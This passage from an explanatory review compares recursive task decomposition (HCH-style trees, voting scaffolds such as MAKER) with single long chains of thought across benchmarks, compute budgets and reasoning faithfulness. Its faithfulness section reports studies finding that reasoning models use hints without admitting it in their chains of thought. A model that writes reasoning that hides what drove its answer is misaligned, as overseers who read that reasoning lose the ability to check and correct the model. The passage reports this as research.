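| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |
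| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98 | 95 | 64 |

On hard puzzles, the larger models did about as well as chance. The recursive model scored only 64 percent, but random guessing would score that high less than 1 percent of the time, so part of what it learned carried over to longer searches.

The table can't show how much of this came from recursion. The larger models received only a prompt, and their scores come from another study, while the small model had trained on thousands of steps of the right procedure. A model trained on the same searches, each written out as a single text, might also have beaten the larger models.

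Yang and colleagues made that comparison in Go. They trained three networks from scratch, each with about 3.2 million parameters, to determine which player can force a win on a 4×4 board. All three learned from the same exact searches, written in different forms. The first was trained on each search as a single chain of thought. The second used PENCIL, which keeps one context but erases finished reasoning and retains the result. The third, the recursive network, handled each position in its own frame and returned only "Win" or "Lose" to the parent frame.

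| Measure | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search record correct, familiar lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole search record correct, longer searches | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right winner, familiar lengths | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right winner and a valid search, familiar lengths | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Most tokens visible at one step | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

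For the longer searches, they trained on the 80,000 positions with the shortest records and tested on some of the 20,000 with the longest. With each record written as one text, the test records averaged 6,956 tokens, about ten times the training average.

In the scoring of whole search records, the network predicted every token from the correct text up to that point, so an early mistake couldn't mislead it later. A score of 38.5 percent therefore isn't the share of long games that the network would solve when working from its own output. The tests of whether the networks named the right winner did use their own output, but only on positions like those in training.

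The whole record matters because, with two possible answers and a small board, a network can often name the winner by a shortcut. As the two rows on winners show, all three networks named the right winner at least 96 percent of the time, but the chain-of-thought network did so by a valid search in only 81.6 percent of cases.

### Recursive language models at depths 2 and 3

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder at greater depths, though neither model had been trained to recurse. On OOLONG, as described earlier, extra levels of recursion made little difference to GPT-5 and lowered Qwen3-Coder's score. The table gives the percentage scores on the other three tasks.

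| Task and root model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| CodeQA, GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp+, GPT-5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| BrowseComp+, Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

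GPT-5's scores on OOLONG-Pairs are the best evidence here that depth helps. They rise with each increase in depth, while the average cost of a question is $0.33 at depths 1 and 2 and only $0.39 at depth 3. From depth 2 onwards, a sub-call can run code of its own, which is probably a better way to pair up hundreds of entries than writing them all out. That wouldn't explain the further 10.5-point rise at depth 3, which adds a level but no new kind of node. The task has only 20 questions, so part of the rise may be chance.

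The depth in these tests is a maximum, so a score at depth 3 may come from a mixture of deep and shallow trees.

Greater depth did not improve Qwen3-Coder's results on OOLONG-Pairs and made them worse on CodeQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors. To support this explanation, they counted the depth-1 runs that contained at least one syntax error. Qwen3-Coder had many more such runs than GPT-5, even among runs that ended with the right answer.

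The explanation is plausible, but the counts come from trees where only the root writes code. The explanation also doesn't fit BrowseComp+, where Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 44.7 percent at depth 1 to 68.0 percent at depth 2. Averaged over these three tasks and OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder scored about 43, 42 and 41 percent at depths 1, 2 and 3, and GPT-5 scored about 67, 70 and 71 percent.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Daren Wang raised the depth limit from 1 to 2 for two other models, and no score improved.

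| Task and model | Direct prompt | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one hidden fact, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Finding one hidden fact, Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Each score rests on only 20 questions, so no drop between depth 1 and depth 2 amounts to more than about three questions. The slowdown is clearer. DeepSeek's average time to find one hidden fact rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2, and Kimi K2's average reached 545.5 seconds at depth 2. But on the same test, DeepSeek's token use fell from about 25,000 per question at depth 1 to 20,000 at depth 2, which Wang attributes partly to runs that broke down early.

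He also read the transcripts. In one depth-2 run, DeepSeek had to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, which were a made-up string of digits. After more than four minutes, it returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make atomic nuclei especially stable. Wang concludes that deep recursion made the model lose track of the text. A sub-call may have received the question without the passage and answered from general knowledge, as an isolated node would have to.

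In another depth-2 run, DeepSeek had to compare how often two kinds of question appeared in an OOLONG text. It spent 741.5 seconds labelling the questions one by one, tallying them and writing out its reasoning, then didn't answer in the format the prompt requested. Wang also describes runs that kept launching new calls to check answers they already had. A depth limit doesn't prevent this, because a node can make any number of calls one after another.

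### How mistakes grow with the tree

Some of this trouble would arise even with much better models. Suppose every node above the bottom splits its question into four, every node does its own part correctly 99 percent of the time, and the final answer is right only if every node is. The tree then succeeds with probability 0.99ᴺ, where N is the number of nodes.

| Depth | Nodes | Success with one run per node | Success with a three-way vote at each node |
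|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 21 | 81% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 85 | 43% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 341 | 3% | 90% |

The chance of failure grows with the number of nodes, and depth matters because it multiplies them. A chain of 85 nodes, each calling the next, would also succeed 43 percent of the time. As Yang and colleagues point out, a chain of thought with as many steps runs the same risk. Recursion gives some protection because a child's reasoning disappears when the child returns, but a wrong answer still reaches the parent.

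The long Go searches, for example, averaged 316 frames each, and the network got 38.5 percent of whole records right. If every frame was equally likely to be wrong and mistakes were independent, that corresponds to about 99.7 percent accuracy on a single frame, so an error rate of about 0.3 percent per frame was enough to make most records wrong.

The arithmetic applies to questions where every part must be right and no one checks the answers. Real trees can tolerate more errors, since parents may catch mistakes and some nodes need only one good answer.

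The last column of the table shows the effect of checking by vote, where the scaffold runs each node three times and keeps the majority answer. A node then fails only if at least two of the three runs are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. For the tree of depth 3, voting increases the number of runs from 85 to 255 and the chance of success from 43 to 97.5 percent.

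Using the same 255 runs to produce three complete trees and voting only on their final answers would do worse than a single tree. Each tree is right 43 percent of the time, so at least two of the three would be right only 39 percent of the time. Voting at every node works better because it can correct a mistake before anything else depends on it.

### A million steps without a mistake

The largest test of this idea is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move makes the solution fail. In earlier tests that the paper cites, leading reasoning models of 2025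 could solve the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks when they wrote all the moves in one answer.

Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call for every move. Each call receives a description of the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position after it. The scaffold then passes the new position to the next call.

For each move, the scaffold collects answers until one has k more votes than any other, a rule they call "first-to-ahead-by-k". With k = 3, three identical answers in a row settle the move. If the second answer differs from the others, the move needs five votes, four against one. When a call gives the right answer with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability:

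1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing all s moves is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power s. Suppose one call in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, the system would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With k = 2, it would finish without a mistake about 35 percent of the time, and with k = 3 about 99.9 percent. The k needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

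The formulas also show why the calls should be small. If each call produced many moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if they matched on every move. With one mistake per 100 moves, calls of 100 moves each would make the whole task about 2.7 times as expensive, and calls of 1,000 moves each would make it about 23,000 times as expensive.

The scaffold also doesn't count an answer as a vote if it runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, because both are signs that the model has become confused. Error rates rose to around 10 percent once an answer passed about 700 tokens. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The rule mainly helped by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

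Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model not trained for long reasoning, because they estimated it would be the cheapest OpenAI model for the job. With k = 3, the system needed more than three million calls and made every move correctly. Most moves were settled after three votes, and one took 18 rounds.

The puzzle suits the method in several ways. The strategy is in every prompt, so no call has to work out a plan. The position of the disks contains everything a call needs, so calls can work in isolation. Every position has one correct next move under the strategy, which makes votes easy to compare. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. A short program could solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, but they chose it to test how reliably a model can carry out a very long series of steps.

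The result provides little evidence about decomposition in HCH's sense, because a developer fixed the steps, an ordinary loop made the calls, and no run of the model called another. One could rewrite the loop as recursion by having each node make one move and call a copy of itself to finish, as Hubinger's copies do in a long computation. The tree would then be a chain about a million levels deep, but the model still wouldn't choose the steps. Meyerson and colleagues describe the automatic discovery of good decompositions as an open question.

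### Errors that a vote repeats

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, since otherwise extra votes make the mistake more likely to win. If a model picks the right move 40 percent of the time and the same wrong move 60 percent of the time, the formula gives a 23 percent chance of success with k = 3 and 2 percent with k = 10.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They put the solution strategy in the prompt, made a separate call for each move, and used the same voting rule with a lead of three. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76 percent of runs with 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), 16 percent with 12 (168 moves), and none with 13 (195 moves).

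Errors are spread differently in Checkers Jumping than in the Towers of Hanoi. On the Hanoi puzzle with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on every move. On Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most moves but above 50 percent on a few, where the model tended to make the same mistake each time. GPT-5.2 had the same trouble with different positions. The length of the task doesn't explain the failures, because with voting GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 14 pieces on each side, in none with 15, and in 96 percent of runs with 16.

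Voting also can't fix mistakes caused by the wording of a subquestion. Three copies that receive the family's question about the train may all quote the price of one seat, and the scaffold will record a unanimous but useless answer. Repetition helps HCH even less, because exact copies of Hugh asked the same question in the same words will reply identically unless his answers vary at random.

Pushkin and Abbé got past the hard moves by giving the model more context for them:

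1. The scaffold asks for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts them.
2. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It keeps only the answers that match the moves already made.
3. It counts which move each answer gives for the current position, and continues until one leads by three votes.

A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and a model still writing the sequence has a chance to correct the mistake. Starting one move earlier also helps, because a position that is hard to continue from may be easier to pass through. With this method, o4-mini succeeded in 100, 56 and 76 percent of runs with 11, 12 and 13 pieces on each side, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with 15. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the rise from 56 to 76 percent may be partly noise.

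The method gives up some isolation, since each run now works through several steps in one text. Pushkin and Abbé also found that the hard moves differ widely between models, and suggested combining several models. Such a program might make fewer mistakes than one that asks the same model repeatedly, but it would no longer have the same answerer at every node, as HCH does.

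## Recursive decomposition against one long chain of thought

Pushkin and Abbé got past the hard moves in their puzzle by letting each run work through more steps in one text. A developer could go further and replace the tree with one model that reasons for as long as the whole tree would have. Many reported gains for trees don't show whether the tree would beat this single chain, because the trees also used more computation than the methods they were compared with.

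Comparisons at matched compute give both programs the same amount of computing. Most studies that attempt this compare a single agent with a multi-agent system, in which several runs of a model share a task, often with different instructions. An HCH-like tree is one such system, and another is debate, in which runs read and criticise each other's answers.

### What counts as the same spend

Researchers can measure a program by the tokens it writes, the tokens it reads, its price, or the time until the answer arrives. A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An agent that works in steps rereads its whole context at every step, so it often reads far more than it writes. Providers charge more for a written token than for a read one, and many discount text that the model has already read in the same session.

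Suppose the family in Lyon wants an answer based on 20 web pages of 3,000 tokens each. A single agent opens one page per step and writes 300 tokens of notes per page. In a tree, four nodes read five pages each, write notes of the same length, and each send the root a 500-token report. The root writes 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 1,000-token answer. The table assumes a price of $1 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and a writing speed of 100 tokens per second. It leaves out the question, the rereading of notes and the time spent reading.

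| Measure | Single agent | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens read | 630,000 | 182,000 |
| Price with no discount | $0.69 | $0.28 |
| Price if rereading costs a tenth | $0.18 | $0.17 |
| Time, with the four nodes running at once | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Time, with the four nodes running in turn | 60 seconds | 100 seconds |

The single agent writes fewer tokens than the tree, but the tree reads fewer because no node holds more than five pages. The discount makes their prices almost equal. If the single agent opened all 20 pages in one step, it would read 60,000 tokens, fewer than the tree.

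Real agents show similar ratios. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Comparing systems at equal total tokens would mostly have penalised multi-agent systems for giving each agent the same instructions, so Yang and Shi matched the number of tokens written, including hidden reasoning.

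Average tokens per agent can also be misleading, because the cost of a run depends on its total tokens. On web development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising as the team grew.

### The case for one chain

Everything a single chain has read or written stays in its context, while a tree passes on only short messages. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn this into a mathematical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context of the single chain, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then:

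I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much information one variable gives about another. By the data processing inequality, rewriting C as messages M can't add information about the answer. The best possible guess from C is also wrong no more often than the best possible guess from M, because the single chain can write the same messages itself and apply any method that works on them.

In the Lyon example, the message "€150" leaves out the four travellers.

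One limit of this argument, which Tran and Kiela point out, is that real models don't use all of a long context equally well. If the single chain effectively works from a damaged copy of C, the inequality no longer guarantees that it does at least as well as a program working from the messages.

Second, the inequality compares the best possible guessers, no matter how much computation they need. A 200-digit number determines its prime factors, but a reader who receives the factors in a message is much better off than one who has to find them. A message can therefore save the reader computation even when it adds no information. So the inequality can't show which program gets further with 5,000 tokens.

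A model working in a single chain can also correct itself. If it finds at step 40 that step 10 was wrong, it can go back and redo it with all the steps in between still in its context. In a tree, the call that made the mistake has usually returned its answer by then, and its reasoning has been discarded. The parent call has to detect the error from the answer alone and then make a new call.

Splitting a task can also create work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) describes an agent that has to make a diorite wall in a Minecraft-like game. Working alone, it looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and makes the wall, in three turns. A team assigns one agent to look up the recipe, a second to handle the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes a single search, and the second agent's job is unnecessary because every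 agent can already see the inventory.

### The case for a tree

A tree gives every node a fresh context. In the arithmetic experiments by Yang and colleagues, the network given one frame at a time stayed accurate on computations where the network given everything did no better than chance. GPT-5.2 also did worse on most of LongCoT-Mini when it followed a plan for many subproblems in one text.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make items in a crafting game, once as a single agent and once as an agent that could call copies of itself. With a context window of 8,000 tokens, the recursive agent solved 95 percent of tasks and the single agent 24 percent. With a window large enough for any of the tasks, the figures were 96 and 73 percent. Much of the recursive agent's advantage therefore came from getting around the window limit, but some remained without that limit.

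Tran and Kiela directly tested the effect of a bad context. They gave Qwen3-30B questions that require four linked facts, capped its thinking at 1,000 tokens, and damaged the text in four ways. They compared the single chain with a sequence of workers that each do one step and pass a message to the next.

- **Random replacement:** with 30 percent of the tokens swapped for random ones, the single chain led. At 70 percent, the workers were clearly ahead.
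- **Masking:** hiding tokens behind a placeholder had a similar effect, and the workers again led at 70 percent.
- **Deletion:** the two were close at moderate levels, and the single chain had a small edge at the heaviest.
- **Irrelevant sentences on a similar topic:** the single chain led throughout, by less than it did on clean text.

The irrelevant sentences are the closest of the four to an ordinary crowded context window, and the workers never caught up there. The experiment is better evidence for splitting when the text is corrupted than when it is merely long. But it is a mild test of length compared with the million-token document collections that Zhang and colleagues used.

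The last advantage is speed. Independent subquestions can run at the same time, while a single chain has to write every token in order.

### Equal thinking budgets on short questions

Tran and Kiela's main experiment used FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several facts from general knowledge. They capped each system's thinking tokens, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and final answer. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Qwen3-30B, and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

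The multi-agent systems divided the cap among their workers in five ways. In two of them, a planner splits the question, either into ordered steps that workers do in sequence or into independent subtasks that workers do in parallel. In the other three, workers address the whole question by taking different roles such as solver and sceptic, debating each other, or making independent attempts for a judge to choose from. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the four models and two question sets.

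| Cap on thinking tokens | Single chain | Steps in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Roles | Debate | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
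| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single chain lost only at 100 tokens, too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. At larger budgets, the three designs whose workers see the whole question almost caught up with it, but the two that split the question did not. Parallel subtasks, the closest of the five to an HCH tree, stayed 2.7 to 4.9 points behind at every cap from 500 tokens up.

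Some individual results went the other way. On MuSiQue with a cap of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0 percent with debate and 41.9 percent with a single chain. Tran and Kiela count two systems as tied if their statistical uncertainty ranges overlap. This test is loose because systems with overlapping ranges can still differ by more than chance.

With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash's visible reasoning averaged fewer than 300 tokens as a single chain and about 500 in the sequence of workers. Tran and Kiela trace this to how Gemini's interface handles budgets, which gives a system with several calls more thinking for the same requested budget. The extra thinking favoured the workers, so it can't explain why the single chain beat them.

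The result covers short text questions answered without tools. A single chain has little text to process on such questions, so a tree's main advantages hardly apply.

### A budget shared by agents with tools

Kim and colleagues tested agents that search the web, use software and act over many turns. They ran nine models on most of six benchmarks, as a single agent and as four kinds of team, for 260 combinations. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and combines the results, like the root of a depth-1 tree that can ask several rounds of questions. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the scaffold joins their outputs without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

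| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench, office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
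| PlanCraft, planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the centralised team's 80.8 percent gain on Finance-Agent is 28 percentage points. A question about a merger divides easily into regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations, which three agents can research separately. The single agent researched them one after another and ran out of turns before it had covered enough. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the previous one, and every kind of team did much worse than one agent.

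Kim and colleagues gave all systems the same average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the teams used more by other measures. A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and had 21.5 successes per unit of tokens, compared with 67.7. Since the two succeeded about equally often overall (46.3 and 46.6 percent), the team must have used roughly three times as many tokens by that count. The difference makes the result on PlanCraft, where the teams lost anyway, more convincing and the one on Finance-Agent less so.

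The study's best-known conclusion is that a team tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 percent of the time, and to hurt above that. This rule of thumb correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each combination had only 20 tasks, so each score could easily be off by 20 points. The interaction behind the threshold also stops being statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues present the interaction as a direction rather than a confirmed effect.

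The reported growth in errors, 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, is an estimate of the extra work that mistakes cause, based on records of the runs. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for the teams as for a single agent.

### One ledger for a customer-service team

Yang and Shi tested the 45 percent rule on customer-service agents, using simulated conversations with an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In their multi-agent system, an orchestrator talks to the customer, a second agent works with the database, and a third advises on company policy, all running the same model.

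To set the team's budget in advance, they first ran the single agent without a limit for each model and company, and found the number of written tokens that 75 percent of its conversations stayed within. The team's agents shared a budget of four times that number for each conversation, which was enough to cover the single agent's longest conversation.

The team still did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the checks for technical faults, and tied in the other. On average, the success rate fell by 28 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3 percent of the telephone company's cases alone but 10.7 percent as a team, which ran out of budget in 68 percent of the conversations. In the two combinations where the single agent was clearly below 45 percent and the rule therefore predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a budget limit, the team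 at best matched the single agent, with a median token output 5.5 times as high.

This is not a fair test of every team, because the orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used. The database agent carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change a record exactly as written, because many of them named tools or settings that didn't exist, or the agent refused them. When Yang and Shi later showed the orchestrator the tool descriptions in a small trial, the share rose to 13 of 18 orders, but they didn't repeat the main experiment.

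The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. GPT-5.2 did so in the main runs, but with a different model the team gained 10 points in the combination that had been a tie.

Yang and Shi also tested whether teams help weak agents more. If a single agent scores low partly through bad luck, the team's gain over it looks large, so plotting the gain against the agent's own score will show gains shrinking with ability even if they don't. To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured ability by the agent's scores with the other two companies. They found no clear relationship between ability and gain, but their data can't rule out a strong one.

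### Gains that came with a bigger budget

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and starts sub-agents that search different parts in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the work and found them, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

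That comparison didn't hold tokens fixed. Anthropic reports that, across its products, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. These averages weren't measured in the test itself. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80 percent of the differences in performance.

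The model at each node also mattered a lot. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

The system wasted some of the extra tokens. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. When the lead agent wrote only a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then wrote rules into the prompts: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. These and other changes let the system do research in parallel, which cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent.

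The gains Gandhi and colleagues report also came with more computing. The table compares their recursive agent with a single agent on three kinds of task. The steps and times are averages over the tasks that both agents solved or, for the transcripts, the tasks on which both earned some credit.

| Task | Single agent's score | Recursive agent's score | Steps, single and recursive | Seconds, single and recursive |
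|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 97% | 100% | 11 and 21 | 6.6 and 8.8 |
| Crafting, hard | 20% | 88% | 252 and 694 | 180.0 and 73.3 |
| Questions about long game transcripts | 20.3% | 32.0% | 7.1 and 61.5 | 12.6 and 175.4 |
| DeepDive, multi-step web research | 24% | 40% | 5.2 and 121.2 | 13.3 and 233.0 |

On hard crafting tasks, the recursive agent took 2.8 times as many steps but finished 2.5 times faster, because 83.9 percent of its sub-calls in the crafting game ran in parallel. In DeepDive questions, each search depends on the last result, so only 1.6 percent of the sub-calls could overlap, and the recursive agent took 18 times as long.

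The DeepDive result shows why the budget matters. The recursive agent solved 20 of 50 questions (40 percent) and the single agent 12 (24 percent), but the recursive agent took 23 times as many steps. If the single agent could make two independent attempts at each question and always recognise a right answer, it would solve 1 − 0.76², or about 42 percent. It would do worse in practice, because real attempts aren't independent and it can't always recognise a right answer. Gandhi and colleagues didn't try extra attempts, so their result can't separate the benefit of delegating from the benefit of taking more steps. They call for future tests to measure how efficiently agents use computing.

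Zhang and colleagues didn't fix a budget for their recursive language models either. For the cost of one run with sub-calls, GPT-5 alone could have made three attempts on OOLONG and two on OOLONG-Pairs. But the performance gap on OOLONG-Pairs was too wide for a second attempt to close.

### Do the written steps decide the answer?

Besides accuracy, another reason to split a question is to get faithful reasoning, in which the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. A reader needs such reasoning to check the answer.

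Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2023, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They compared three ways of prompting a model:

1. an ordinary chain of thought;
2. a list of subquestions and answers, all written in one text;
3. "factored decomposition", in which separate runs answer the subquestions and a final run combines them.

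"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" tested whether a model's answers depend on its stated reasoning. Some tests cut the reasoning off early or inserted a mistake, then measured how often the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the model probably didn't depend on it. Other tests added a misleading cue to the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, to see whether it swayed the model. Answers depended much more on the stated steps under factored decomposition, in which separate runs answer the subquestions, than under an ordinary chain of thought. Factored decomposition was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought but more accurate than answering with no reasoning.

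Isolation plausibly helps because the node that works out the train fare can't adjust it to suit an answer the root already favours. A model that writes everything in one text can choose the train first and then write costs that support that choice. Even with isolation, the root can still word its subquestions to favour one answer, or ignore the replies.

The 2023 model wasn't trained for long reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, found that models trained for it often used a hint to the answer without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Using a reasoning model at each node doesn't remove this problem, because each node then has its own long chain of thought. In one test by Yang and Shi, hidden reasoning made up 82 percent of a Gemini agent's output.

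Tran and Kiela found a related gap in both designs, where the final answer sometimes doesn't follow from the written steps. Among 72 MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right only with the sequence of workers, the single chain had written the correct answer in its reasoning nine times and then given a different one. Among 124 questions that it got right only as a single chain, the workers had written the correct answer and then given a different one 23 times. These counts don't show what caused the mismatches.

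For reasoning models, isolated subanswers are probably still a better guide than one long chain of thought to how the parts of an answer fit together, because the final run has only those subanswers to work from. It is unclear whether they are also a better guide to how any single node reached its own answer. Testing this would require repeating the 2023 experiments with a reasoning model at every node and the same budget for the single chain.

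### Which tasks suit a tree

Whether recursive decomposition works better than one long chain of thought depends mostly on how much information each part of the task requires from the others, and on whether the material fits in one context window.

| Type of task | Tree against one chain | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lines of research that someone can combine at the end | Wins | Finance-Agent, at equal average reasoning tokens but probably more tokens in total |
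| Text too long for the window, or where nearly every line or pair of lines matters | Wins | Crafting with a small window and OOLONG-Pairs, neither at a fixed budget |
| Heavily corrupted text | Can win | Qwen3-30B with most tokens masked or replaced |
| Office work and software repairs | Roughly ties | Workbench and SWE-bench Verified |
| Short questions that require several linked facts | Loses by a few points | FRAMES and MuSiQue, at equal caps |
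| Steps that each depend on the last | Loses | PlanCraft |
| Conversation with a customer | Loses in the one design tested | Airline, shop and telephone company |

Steps in DeepDive depend on earlier ones, and the recursive agent did better there, but only by doing far more work. Hard crafting tasks also have dependent steps, since an item may need parts that the agent has to make first, but they suit a tree because the agent can make separate parts at the same time.

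The question from Lyon is short, and its parts share an important fact, the number of travellers. A single chain of a few thousand tokens would probably do better than three nodes, because its context would still include the fact that there are four travellers when it priced the train. If the family wanted to compare 400 hotels in Madrid using all their reviews, a tree would be better. The reviews might not fit in one context window, and a separate node could judge each hotel without reading about the others, as long as its subquestion mentioned the family's needs.

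## Training the nodes: imitation, reward and distance from HCH

The model at each node has to split questions and combine answers well, but most models have not been trained to do either. Developers can train the model by imitation or by reward, and the choice affects how closely the program matches HCH, because the machine Hugh consults in HCH imitates him.

### Imitating the overseer or winning his approval

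Iterated amplification began as an alternative to labelling examples or writing a reward function. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, people show the system how to break a task into simpler ones. At the time, OpenAI had tried the idea only on toy problems.

Researchers have since distinguished two versions. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M.

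- **Imitative amplification** trains M to give the answers that Amp(M) gives, then repeats the step with the improved M.
- **Approval-based amplification** trains M to give the answers that Amp(M) rates most highly, and repeats in the same way.

Suppose the question is how much the train to Madrid costs for the family. In the imitative version, a person works out €600 with the model's help, and the next model learns to answer €600. In the approval-based version, the model proposes an answer, and the person, with the model's help, judges how good it is.

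With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitative amplification leads to HCH. Every node in HCH is a person, so all the effort to find good answers comes from people the developers have chosen and can instruct. Hubinger hopes that this would make HCH safe, though the people could still give bad answers by accident or on purpose.

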